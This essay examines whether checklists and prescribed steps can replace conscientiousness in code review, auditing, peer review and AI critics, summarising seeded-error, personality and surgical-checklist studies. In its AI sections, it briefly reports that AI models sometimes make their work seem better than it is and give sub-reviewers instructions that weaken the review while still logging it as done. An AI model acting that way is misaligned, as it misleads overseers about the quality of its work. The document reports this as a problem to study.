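# Whether procedure can replace conscientiousness in code review, auditing, peer review and AI critics

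## What procedure and conscientiousness each contribute to finding an error

Programmers read each other's code, auditors test a company's accounts, and scientists referee each other's papers, all to find mistakes in someone else's work. Careful and careless reading look much the same to whoever runs the review. A referee who spends a day checking a paper's equations and one who only skims the abstract may send back similar reports approving it. Organisations often respond by issuing checklists, requiring sign-offs, adding a second reviewer, or prescribing the tests a reviewer must run. How much of a careful reviewer's work can such requirements replace?

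Hospitals and audit firms have long faced this question. It has become pressing for AI because many people now use AI models as reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports that peer review by language models reached production scale in 2026. Other AI models also produce a growing share of the work that needs reviewing. Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) argues that models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. According to the essay, having a separate copy of the model review the work helps but has systematic limitations. A developer who cannot tell whether an AI reviewer is really trying to find faults might make it follow a set of steps, as hospitals do with their staff.

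### Procedure, conscientiousness and diligence

Procedure means steps that an organisation fixes in advance and that a reviewer must follow regardless of inclination. Conscientiousness is the tendency to be careful, thorough and dutiful across tasks. Psychologists count it among the "Big Five" personality traits and usually measure it by questionnaire.

Diligence is narrower than conscientiousness. It is the effort a reviewer puts into finding errors in a given task, beyond what anyone can check or demand. A conscientious auditor with six other files due on Friday may put little diligence into the seventh, and a usually careless programmer may spend a whole evening on one bug out of curiosity. An organisation wants diligence on the file at hand. It cares about conscientiousness because conscientious people are supposed to be diligent without prompting, and about procedure because procedure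 might make it matter less how diligent reviewers are.

In a code review, a programmer posts a proposed change to a shared program, one or more colleagues read it and comment, and the change is added once a reviewer approves it. The review is called ad hoc if reviewers get no instructions on what to look for or how. In a financial audit, accountants from outside a company examine a sample of its transactions and balances, collect evidence such as confirmations from its bank, and give an opinion on whether the accounts contain material misstatements (ones large enough to sway somebody who relies on them). Professional standards prescribe much of this work. In journal peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few experts in the field, who report on its faults and merits, and the editor then decides whether to publish it.

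Surgical and cockpit teams use short checklists to confirm specific items at fixed moments, such as the patient's identity before the first cut or the flap setting before take-off. They already know what could be wrong and only have to check whether it is. A code reviewer or referee has to find an error that nobody has identified yet, and an auditor may be looking for one that someone has deliberately hidden. The success of checklists in operating theatres therefore does not guarantee that they will work in code review, peer review or auditing.

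Judging a procedure also requires distinguishing recorded compliance from fidelity. Recorded compliance is the share of cases in which staff are recorded as having followed the procedure. Fidelity is how closely they actually followed the steps as intended, based on observation or a log.

An AI critic is an AI model that people use to find faults in code, papers or other work. The model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that splits a task into steps, supplies tools such as a calculator or a search engine for papers, and may force some steps to run. These are required steps; the model can skip the others. The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues includes a system of each kind. Their own reviewer, Skepthical, always retrieves the papers that a manuscript cites. They gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code access to online papers and the same operating instructions, but its scaffold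 did not force it to fetch the cited papers.

Inference-time compute is the computing that a model uses while it answers, for instance on longer reasoning or repeated attempts. It is an AI critic's closest equivalent to the hours an auditor spends on a file, and a developer can measure it just as an audit firm can measure hours. Neither measurement shows what the compute or the hours were used for. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models sometimes give the reviewers they launch instructions that lead to a much less serious or critical review, which still counts as a review in the developer's log.

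### Measuring what reviewers miss

Records of ordinary work cannot show how good a reviewer is at finding errors, because they include only the errors the reviewer found. If a code reviewer logs 12 defects in a month, the code may have held 13 or 60. If the reviewer logs only two, colleagues may have written clean code, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Some missed errors surface later as crashes, lawsuits or retractions, but many never do.

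Experimenters get around this by placing known errors, called seeded errors, in a document or program to see whether reviewers find them. The detection rate is the share of known errors that a reviewer finds and reports. If a document has 20 seeded errors and a reviewer reports 12, the detection rate is 60%.

Zubeldia and colleagues applied the method to 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. An AI agent edited each paper's source text to introduce subtle, clear and blatant errors in mathematics, numbers, citations and a general category that included contradictions between sections. The mathematical errors ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to a change that made an equation's dimensions absurd. The citation errors ranged from a slight shift in a quoted value to a reversal of the cited paper's conclusion. The altered papers contained 357 errors in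 all. Grading the errors matters because a single detection rate can hide the fact that a reviewer catches only the obvious ones.

A detection rate also means little without some count of false alarms, since a reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch everything. The false-positive rate is the share of a reviewer's reported errors that are not errors. If the reviewer above made 15 reports, 12 right and 3 wrong, the rate is 20%. Some experimenters instead give specificity, the share of sound items that the reviewer leaves alone, which can create a very different impression. A reviewer who wrongly flags 10 out of 1,000 sound lines of code has a specificity of 99%, but if the same reviewer also flags 10 real errors, the false-positive rate is 50%.

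To measure false positives, Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review an unaltered copy of every paper. Panels of AI models, with mechanical checks for numbers and mathematics, sorted the complaints about these copies into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases, because even an unaltered paper may contain real mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71, but did not measure how many false positives it produced.

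Seeding has its own weaknesses. Litvak and Zubeldia and colleagues both acknowledge that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones authors make. The choice of errors can also change the result considerably. The seven errors in Litvak's test that no system found were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have shown that the systems missed these omissions.

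The number of planted errors matters too, at least for human reviewers. People who search for something rare give up sooner and miss more, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, asked students to find a rotated letter T among 24 shapes, most of them misaligned Ls. The students' hit rate minus their false-alarm rate averaged 0.56 when half of the displays contained a T, but only 0.40 when a tenth did. A test with many planted errors may therefore overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work, where errors are scarcer and reviewers would stop looking sooner. Zubeldia and colleagues put no more than four errors in any one copy, to stay near the density they expected of a real paper, while Litvak's papers averaged ten.

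### Looking, recognising and reporting

A reviewer has to do several things to catch an error, and procedure may help with some of them and not others. The breakdown below is a working device for keeping them apart, and not an established model from the literature:

chance of catching an error = chance of looking in the right place × chance of recognising the error when looking × chance of reporting it once recognised

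Looking means paying attention to the place that contains the error, such as a line of code, a ledger entry or the part of a methods section where a control group should appear. Recognising means seeing that something there is wrong, which takes knowledge and usually some reasoning. Reporting means saying so, even if the author is senior or the release is due tomorrow.

In an invented example, a reviewer looks in the right place half of the time, recognises 60% of the errors there, and reports 90% of those. The chance of catching an error is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. A rule that makes the reviewer look everywhere raises the chance of looking to 1.0 and doubles the chance of catching an error to 0.54. Enforcing the rule more strictly cannot raise it further, because the reviewer still fails to recognise 40% of all errors and recognises but does not report another 6%.

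The 0.54 figure is probably too high, because the 60% recognition rate comes from the places the reviewer chose to look, which may be the ones they understand best. If recognition is only 40% in the other half, the total is 0.27 + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.45. The rule might also change how the reviewer reads. A reviewer who rushes through every required item to finish might recognise only 30% of the errors. Full coverage would then yield 1.0 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, the same as before the rule, even though the records would show perfect compliance.

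Conscientiousness could affect whether a reviewer looks in the right place, recognises the error or reports it. A careful reviewer opens the file even if nobody would know it had gone unread, works through the equation instead of skimming it, and raises the awkward objection. Suppose first that the trait affects only looking, so that a careful reviewer looks in the right place 90% of the time and a careless one 30%, while both recognise 60% of the errors they look at and report 90% of those they recognise. They catch 49% and 16% of errors respectively. A procedure that forces both to look in the right place raises both rates to 54%, and the difference between the reviewers disappears. But suppose the trait also affects recognition, so that the careful reviewer recognises 70% of errors and the careless one 40%. The same procedure then raises the careless reviewer's catch rate from 11% to 36%,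 still well below the careful reviewer's 63%.

### Personality in strong and weak situations

Psychologists have a general version of the idea that rules can stand in for character. They call how tightly a setting dictates behaviour its situational strength, and the stronger the situation, the less personality should matter. *Dissecting Situational Strength* (Dalal, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) explains the term with the standard example of a traffic light. Nearly everybody stops at red, so knowing that a driver is cautious does little to help predict what they will do. At yellow, cautious drivers stop and daring ones speed up. If the same holds at work, conscientiousness should predict performance well where people choose how to do the job, and poorly where they have to follow rules.

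Meyer, Dalal and Hermida divided situational strength into four facets in *A Review and synthesis of situational strength in the organizational sciences*. Clarity is how available and easy to understand the cues about a person's duties are. Consistency is how well those cues agree with each other. Constraints are outside limits on a person's freedom to decide and act, and consequences are how much depends on what the person does. A mandatory review checklist mostly adds clarity and constraints. Making an auditor personally liable for missed fraud adds consequences but doesn't specify how to look for it.

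*Autonomy as a Moderator* (Barrick and Mount, 1993), an early test, found a correlation of 0.25 between conscientiousness and supervisors' ratings of job performance among 146 managers. That corresponds to about 6% of the variation in ratings. The relation was stronger among managers with a lot of autonomy than among those with little.

Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio compared occupations in a 2009 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. According to a summary by Dalal and colleagues, the correlation between conscientiousness and performance was 0.09 in occupations with extremely strong situations, such as nuclear equipment technicians and subway operators, and 0.24 in extremely weak ones, such as curators and poets. The usual figure across all occupations is 0.13. Squaring the correlations shows that the trait is associated with under 1% of the variation in performance at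 the strong end and nearly 6% at the weak end. The meta-analysis later needed a three-page correction, Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio's *Erratum* (2012), so the exact figures deserve some caution. Kepes and McDaniel, in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, argue that the literature as a whole exaggerates how well the trait predicts performance. If they are right, procedure has less to replace than it seems, at least for the kind of performance that supervisors rate.

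Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, collected correlations between personality and performance from earlier studies and tested which features of a job predicted how strong they were. They separated the process of the work (how unstructured and varied it was, and how much freedom it gave) from the weight of its outcomes (the impact of decisions, the consequences of error, and responsibility for other people's health and safety). Conscientiousness was more strongly linked to performance in jobs with a freer process, with a regression coefficient of 0.30. The coefficient for the weight of outcomes was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. This second result fits poorly with the theory that grave consequences make nearly everyone careful, which predicts a weaker link when more is at stake. It suggests that telling reviewers how much depends on them is a poor substitute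 for structuring what they do.

Judge and Zapata also expected conscientiousness to matter more in jobs that demand attention to detail, and found the opposite (a coefficient of −0.19). Perhaps such jobs attract and keep mostly careful people, who differ too little in conscientiousness to show a strong correlation. The same explanation could also undermine the comparison between occupations more generally. Employers screen and train nuclear technicians heavily, and uniformly careful technicians would produce a low correlation even if the plant's rules contributed nothing.

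More importantly, these findings do not show that procedure can replace conscientiousness. A low correlation shows that careful and careless people perform alike, but not how well they perform. The correlation would fall to zero if a rule raised every reviewer to the careful reviewer's detection rate, but also if it kept everyone so busy with forms that nobody found much. The research also mostly measures job performance through ratings by supervisors or others, not errors found. Supervisors cannot see the errors a reviewer missed, for the same reason that a defect log cannot show them, and may well give high marks for prompt and tidy paperwork.

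Peltier and Becker's rare-target experiment is closer to error finding because it counted hits and misses directly. Its 141 participants also filled in a short personality questionnaire, and their conscientiousness scores had no detectable relation to how well they found rare targets (a correlation of −0.04). However, spotting a letter T is very different from spotting a flaw in an argument, and about four questions can measure conscientiousness only crudely. Other search experiments have found a small positive link. Still, this result gives little support to the idea that an organisation can get good searchers by hiring conscientious people.

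Accuracy on the rare-target task did correlate with persistence, measured as the time participants spent on displays that turned out to contain no target (r = 0.79). Time spent before giving up is about as close as a laboratory task gets to measuring diligence, although it may partly reflect ability, since people with better visual working memory also searched for longer. A rule that makes everyone take longer might not help, because in earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, which Peltier and Becker review, forcing observers to respond more slowly did not increase the number of rare targets they found. The observers may have waited out the delay without searching any harder.

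## How checklists direct attention in code review

Making people search for longer achieves little if they don't know where to search. The usual remedy in code review is a checklist, a list of questions about what could be wrong with the code. In most of the experiments below, reviewers with a checklist found no more errors than reviewers without one, although in two of the main ones the reviewers without a checklist already knew what kinds of error to look for.

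### What a checklist question leaves to the reader

In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading of Code*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) gave programmers a one-page checklist of 27 questions for programs written in C. One question was whether array indices stay within bounds. An array is a row of values, and C numbers a row of ten from 0 to 9, so a program that tries to read number 10 gets whatever comes next in memory.

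Suppose a reviewer is reading a loop with this mistake. The checklist question reminds them of a kind of error they may not have been thinking about, and gives them a reason to recheck every place the program uses an index, including those they skimmed. But they still have to work out what value the index reaches on the last pass through the loop, and the question contains no method for doing that. A reviewer can also tick the box after glancing at the loop and thinking it looks normal.

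A checklist mostly affects whether the reviewer looks in the right place. It may help a little with reporting, because the reviewer has to record any "no" on the form. Recognising the error still depends almost entirely on the reviewer.

Laitenberger and colleagues list other weaknesses. Organisations usually base their questions on past defects, so the list may miss new kinds of error. Each reviewer has to check everything and can be overwhelmed by detail. A ticked list also doesn't record the reasoning behind the ticks, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) adds that it is unclear how people use checklists. They might go through the whole program once for each question, or read it once and answer all the questions at the end. It seems unlikely that many reviewers go through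 a program 27 times to answer 27 questions.

### Giving each reviewer a search procedure

Scenario-based reading replaces the questions with instructions for finding particular kinds of error, and gives different reviewers different instructions. In perspective-based reading, which is one version of it, each reviewer takes the role of somebody with a particular interest in the code. Laitenberger and colleagues used two roles:

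- The code analyst draws a diagram of which functions call which. Starting with the functions that call no others, the analyst works out from the code what each one does, writes that down, and compares the description with the specification (the document that lays down what the program should do).
- The tester draws the same diagram but then invents test cases that exercise every branch and loop. The tester works through the code by hand with those inputs and compares the results with the specification.

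A tester who traces the faulty loop with a full array will see the index reach 10, even if they weren't thinking about array bounds. The procedure therefore helps testers recognize faults as well as look for them. It also produces a diagram, descriptions and test cases that someone else can inspect.

Porter and Votta compared ad hoc, checklist and scenario reading in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. They first ran the experiment with Victor Basili on 48 graduate students, then repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The readers worked in teams of three and inspected requirements specifications, not code. The specification for a water-level monitor had 24 pages and 42 known faults, and the one for a car's cruise control had 31 pages and 26 known faults. All the faults were either in the original documents or introduced by accident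 when the experimenters adapted them.

Scenario readers had a higher detection rate than checklist readers or ad hoc readers, among both students and professionals. They were better at finding the faults their scenarios targeted and no worse at finding the rest. Checklist readers did no better than ad hoc readers.

However, even the ad hoc readers had some guidance, because Porter and Votta gave everyone a list of fault categories, such as missing functionality and ambiguous or inconsistent information. The checklist turned these categories into detailed questions, and the scenarios turned the questions into procedures. The experiment therefore suggests that detailed questions don't help people who already know the categories, but it didn't test whether a checklist helps someone who has no guidance at all.

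Laitenberger and colleagues mention two later student experiments that failed to confirm the advantage of scenarios. A meta-analysis of five experiments still favoured scenarios, but the size of the effect was very uncertain. In an experiment by Cheng and Jeffery, ad hoc readers found more defects than readers who followed scenarios of a different design, though differences in experience may explain this.

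### The Bosch Telecom experiments

Laitenberger and colleagues tested perspective-based reading on code with 60 professional programmers at the German company Bosch Telecom, running the same experiment three times with 20 people each. Every programmer read one piece of the company's own software with the checklist and another from the perspective of either an analyst or a tester. Half of them used the checklist first. The pieces were 375 to 915 lines long and contained 8 to 16 known defects, most of them seeded by the code's author or another experienced developer. The experimenters then combined the findings of two readers into a team score, always pairing an analyst with a tester for perspective-based reading.

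Teams found between 58% and 78% of the defects on average, depending on the run and the method, and did better with perspective-based reading in all three runs. The published effect sizes imply gains of roughly 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, though the 9-point gain was not statistically significant on its own. Laitenberger and colleagues report a combined effect size of 1.08 standard deviations, a large effect, but their formula increases the figure when the same team's two scores are correlated. Without that adjustment, the three effects are 0.79, 0.42 and 1.06, or about 0.76 on average, which is still a substantial improvement over a reasonable checklist. Perspective-based reading also took less time per defect found, although in the first run individual readers spent 146 minutes on it and only 115 on the checklist.

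Team scores also varied less with perspectives than with the checklist. Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that a more prescriptive method partly removes the influence of individual differences. The average rose while the gap between better and worse teams narrowed, which is roughly what we would expect if procedure can stand in for personal qualities. The evidence is thin, though, because each run had only nine or ten teams. Nobody measured the programmers' conscientiousness either, so the qualities that mattered less could have been skill or experience.

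Why would two specialists beat two generalists? The usual explanation was that specialists duplicate less of each other's work. Laitenberger and colleagues show with a simple model that this is wrong, or at least not sufficient. Let P be the chance that a checklist reader finds any given defect. A perspective reader has a higher chance, H, of finding the defects that the perspective targets and a lower chance, L, of finding the ones that belong to the other reader. If the readers work independently, a team misses a defect only when both members miss it:

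chance that two checklist readers find it = 1 − (1 − P)²

chance that two perspective readers find it = 1 − (1 − H)(1 − L)

With P = 0.5, the checklist team finds 75% of the defects. The perspective team finds 82% if H = 0.8 and L = 0.12, but only 64% if H = 0.6 and L = 0.1, even though its members then overlap least, both finding the same defect only 6% of the time. Dividing up the work therefore improves on the checklist only if the procedure makes readers a good deal better at their own part, enough to make up for what they neglect elsewhere.

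When asked which technique was easiest to use, 34 of the 60 programmers chose the checklist and 11 chose perspective-based reading, the more effective method. An organisation that lets reviewers choose would probably end up with checklists.

The experimenters could confirm from the diagrams and test cases that readers had followed the perspective instructions. They had no such evidence for the checklist, and had to argue that readers had probably used it, since readers found it easy. For the same reason, Porter and Votta did not let teams in their experiment switch from scenarios back to ad hoc or checklist reading. Those methods involve no auditable tasks, so nobody could have told whether a team was still following its scenario.

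### Checklists against ad hoc reading of code

The Bosch experiments had no ad hoc group, so they cannot show whether the checklist was better than reading without one. Akinola and Osofisan made that comparison with 20 final-year computer science students at the University of Ibadan in Nigeria. Ten read a 156-line Java program ad hoc and ten read it with a checklist. The program did matrix arithmetic and contained 18 seeded errors.

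Akinola and Osofisan report no significant difference between checklist and ad hoc readers in detection, time or false positives. In the individual scores they publish, however, ad hoc readers found 46% of the errors on average and checklist readers 33%, and an ordinary t-test on the 20 scores gives p ≈ 0.005. Akinola and Osofisan also grouped their readers into simulated teams of different sizes, which may explain why their own tests found no significant difference. The two groups raised almost the same number of false alarms, 30 and 29.

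The ad hoc readers also spent longer on the task, averaging 59 minutes against 42 for the checklist users. The checklist users may have stopped because they had answered the last question. This is a guess, and 20 students reading one small program are weak evidence. But if it is right, a checklist meant to guarantee a minimum of effort could have the unfortunate side effect of discouraging any more.

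### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

Early experiments comparing checklists with ad hoc reading disagree. In one, undergraduates using checklists found more issues and reported half as many false positives, while others found no difference. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reviews these comparisons and reports the most informative experiment, because it separated the checklist from the instruction that usually comes with it.

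The study's 150 participants were mostly working software engineers. About 71% had at least three years of professional experience, and 65% reviewed code every day. Each reviewed the same 160-line Java change, which let users register for a web service and contained two security vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling, or "hashing", data that attackers can now break quickly.

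Braz and colleagues asked all participants to take the review as seriously as possible, then randomly assigned them to one of four groups. The first group got no further guidance. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and received a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups got the same security instructions plus a checklist, and were asked to work through every item. One of these groups used a general checklist of 22 items, adapted from a widely used industry list, some of which were irrelevant to the change. The other used a tailored checklist of seven items, all relevant. Both checklists included items that pointed towards the two vulnerabilities, and the software warned participants who tried to finish with items unanswered.

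| Guidance | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instructions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instructions and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instructions and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The published table prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

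A couple of sentences about security raised detection of each vulnerability by about 40 percentage points, and neither checklist produced a significant further gain.

Braz and colleagues say that the instructions made reviewers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, and it is larger than the difference in detection rates. Their counts imply that 8 of the 33 reviewers without security instructions (24%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 84 of the other 117 (72%), which is about three times the rate. The odds are the number who succeeded divided by the number who failed, so they are 8/25 = 0.32 without the instructions and 84/33 = 2.55 with them, a ratio of about eight.

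The study also does not firmly establish that checklists don't help. With groups this small, the result for the weak hash is compatible with anything from the tailored checklist lowering detection by about 13 percentage points to raising it by about 28. The result for the logged password is a better reason to doubt that checklists help, since detection was 46% in all three groups with security instructions. A large benefit from the checklist would probably have appeared in at least one of the results.

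### Being asked, knowing, and having a list

Random assignment should have made the four groups about equally careful and skilled. So around 40% of the reviewers in the group without security guidance could presumably have found the logged password but didn't. They weren't necessarily lazy, since they had volunteered and, like everyone else, had been asked to take the task seriously. When Braz and colleagues asked them why they missed it, they most often said they had concentrated on something other than security. One had been reading for structure and readability. Three said that finding the weak hash wasn't their responsibility, and one of those three assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

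A careful reviewer can check readability and tests thoroughly and still miss a leaked password, because thoroughness doesn't determine which errors a reviewer looks for. An organisation can settle that with little effort by saying which errors it cares about. Braz and colleagues describe experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues that found a similar result for writing code. No students stored passwords securely when their task description didn't mention security, while twelve of the students who were told to write a secure solution achieved at least some security.

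The instructions could have changed where reviewers looked or what they thought worth reporting. A reviewer who noticed MD5 but assumed a security team would deal with it would count as a miss in the first group and a success in the second. The experiment cannot separate these effects, though the reviewers' explanations suggest both happened.

Reviewers seem to have missed the weak hash mainly because they lacked the knowledge to recognize it. Anyone can see "MD5" in the code, but only someone who knows that MD5 is broken will see it as an error. Reviewers who missed it despite the security instructions mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, whether or not they also had a checklist. One reviewer with a checklist had looked at the algorithm and judged it "a good choice". A checklist question about cryptography directs such a reviewer to the right line but doesn't help them recognize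 the error.

The checklist's failure with the logged password is harder to explain, because recognising that a password shouldn't be in a log takes much less specialist knowledge, and checklists are supposed to be good at directing attention to overlooked places. Eight reviewers did say that the checklist had made them go back over the code, and one of them had missed the logged data until then. Yet 22 of the 41 reviewers with the tailored checklist still missed the password, even though the list had only seven items. Those who explained why mentioned a lack of attention or said they had been focusing on something else. Some participants admitted that they read the checklist only after the review, or ignored it.

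Braz and colleagues measured the effect of giving reviewers a checklist, which may differ from the effect of reviewers carrying it out. The first effect is arguably more useful to an organisation deciding whether to hand out checklists, but it is weaker evidence of what the steps could achieve if reviewers had to perform them.

Reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the logged password, but time had no significant relation to finding the weak hash. This fits the idea that extra effort can help reviewers notice a line they would otherwise overlook, but can't supply knowledge they don't have. However, the reviewers who took longer may also have differed in other ways.

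Such instructions may help less in everyday work. Telling participants that an experiment is about security strongly suggests that the code contains a security problem. In a real project most changes don't contain one, so the low prevalence effect would probably make a standing instruction to look for vulnerabilities less effective. Braz and colleagues scored only the two vulnerabilities. They did not report how many false alarms the instructions caused, or whether people looking for security problems would have missed ordinary bugs. An organisation that cared about 20 kinds of error would need 20 such instructions, which together would form a checklist.

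### Forcing the steps to run

Reviewers could easily ignore the guidance in Braz and colleagues' experiment. Researchers tested a stricter approach with 70 Java developers at an outsourcing company in India. Some developers reviewed ad hoc, some had an 18-item checklist beside the code, and the rest used a guided checklist that applied the same items to the program class by class and method by method. The guided checklist highlighted the relevant code and did not let reviewers continue until they had marked the item as checked. Each developer reviewed one small change with three defects and two large changes, one with nine defects and the other with ten.

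The average detection rate was low, at 12.5% on the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% on the two large ones. The guided checklist seemed to help on the small change, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for mental effort, stress and time spent. On one of the large changes, its users did slightly worse than ad hoc reviewers. The plain checklist helped somewhat on the other large change. The researchers found no strong relationship between guidance and performance, and the guided checklist took people about half an hour longer.

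Most of these developers had little or no experience of reviewing code, and the program was new to nearly all of them. On average they answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions about the large changes correctly. Their limited understanding probably explains why the guidance helped so little, since looking everywhere doesn't help much when a reviewer recognises few of the errors. With scores this low, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit, so it is better evidence about novices than about guided checklists in general.

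Strickroth (2026), in *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*, found a similar problem among beginners. First-year students in a Java course at LMU Munich reviewed each other's homework. In each round, Strickroth randomly gave them a checklist, a model solution, automated test results, or nothing. The analysis covers 622 reviews by 168 students. For 566 of those reviews, Strickroth could run tests to check whether the reviewed program worked.

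The students correctly approved 92% of the working programs but recognised only 35% of the faulty ones. They recognised 45% of the faulty programs with a checklist, 33% with no support and 30% with a model solution. The differences in overall accuracy between the kinds of support were not statistically significant. The median review took 286 seconds with a checklist, compared with 169 without support. Some of the extra time must have gone into reading the checklist.

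A typical item was "The ISBN validity checks are correct and cover all cases." For a student who doesn't know how to verify that, the item does little more than restate the original assignment.

Showing someone the evidence can do little to help, and the test results are the clearest example. In one task, students could see whether the program had passed its functional tests, the same tests Strickroth used to decide whether it was correct. They still recognised only 40% of the faulty programs. They may have misread the output, distrusted it, or decided that the program was good enough. In the last case, they would have seen the error and chosen not to report it as one, a problem that directing their attention would not fix.

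In 35 of the reviews, students downloaded the program, presumably to run it, although nobody had told them to. They recognised 71% of the faulty programs, compared with 32% for students who only read the code on the screen. Requiring everyone to run the program might not produce the same improvement, because the students who chose to download it may also have been more able or more diligent. A rule would make the others download the file without necessarily making them try the inputs on which the program fails.

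## How surgical checklists prevent forgotten steps

Most items on a surgical checklist, unlike the questions on a code review checklist, concern steps that everyone in the room knows how to carry out, such as giving antibiotics before the first cut. Procedure should therefore be most able to make up for carelessness in surgery, but the evidence is mixed. The best-known study found that deaths roughly halved after hospitals adopted the checklist, while a study of 28 times as many operations found no significant change.

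### What the checklist does

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud during three pauses, as Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) describe in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*:

- Before anaesthesia, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, consent and allergies, the marking of the surgical site, and the equipment for breathing problems or heavy bleeding.
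- Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient and the operation. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns. The team also checks that the patient has had antibiotics within the last hour, if they are needed.
- Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the counts of needles and sponges and the labels on any specimens, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

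The checklist could work by reminding people of steps they know but sometimes forget. A reminder makes somebody look, recognising a missed step takes almost no skill, and the team can usually correct it immediately. The checklist could also work by making the team talk. An anaesthetist who hears that the surgeon expects heavy bleeding can prepare for it, and a nurse who has already spoken once may find it easier to interrupt later. Talking could also help people report problems, and might prevent some that no checklist item mentions. If the checklist works mainly through reminders, it should help patients most in hospitals that used to skip the steps.

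### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist at hospitals in eight countries, including Canada, India and Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards, excluding heart surgery patients. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

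The results reflect the whole programme, of which the checklist was only one part. The researchers told each local leader where the hospital was falling short, then supported the training with a video, a teleconference and a visit. Three hospitals also changed where patients received their antibiotics, because doses given on the ward often came too early or too late.

The researchers tracked six of the steps, including antibiotics, the sponge count and spoken confirmation of the patient's identity. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. The clearest evidence for reminders comes from one of the four hospitals in poorer countries, where correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of patients and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. This hospital had by far the largest fall in complications, but the published figures imply that complications also fell in the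 rest of the study, from about 10% to 7%.

Reminders poorly explain the results at another hospital, in a rich country. It carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.0% to none. Better communication might explain the improvement, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study and all had to start. But nobody could measure how often the briefings took place, and the hospital's initial 1.0% death rate represents only about five deaths.

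Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results. This only partly rules out the effect, because staff without an observer still knew that their hospital was testing the checklist and recording complications.

### The mandate in Ontario

The Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist and, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals during a three-month period before each one adopted its checklist and another afterwards. The hospitals performed 109,341 operations in the earlier periods and 106,370 in the later ones.

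Deaths in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which is compatible with the checklist preventing about a fifth of deaths or none, but not half. The interval for complications was 0.90 to 1.03, which is compatible with a reduction of at most about a tenth.

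The complication figures are less reliable than the death figures because they come from administrative records, which Urbach and colleagues acknowledge are a poorer source than patients' charts or direct follow-up. These records are much less likely to omit a death than a complication, and if they omit most complications, an improvement could go undetected.

Six of the 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among that many hospitals. Any of the six could have published a favorable result by studying only its own patients, and Urbach and colleagues suspect that selective publication of such results has made the checklist look better than it is.

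Results for children were similar. *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016) compared 14,458 operations in the year before October 2009 with 14,314 in the year from October 2010, at 116 hospitals. The complication rate was 4.08% before and 4.12% after. Only one child died across both years, so the study can't show whether checklists affect deaths. Some hospitals had probably adopted a checklist before the first year ended, which would make the two years more alike.

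### A randomised rollout in Norway

In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals would start using the checklist. Specialties that had not yet started served as a comparison for those that had. This design, called a stepped wedge, helps separate the effect of the checklist from other changes over time.

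The headline result is a fall in complications from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the second figure covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. In another 820 operations, the specialty had adopted the checklist but the team left it incomplete or unused. Across all 3,083 operations, the complication rate was 12.4%, still 38% lower than before. This figure is fairer because the study randomized when each specialty received the checklist, but not which teams completed it.

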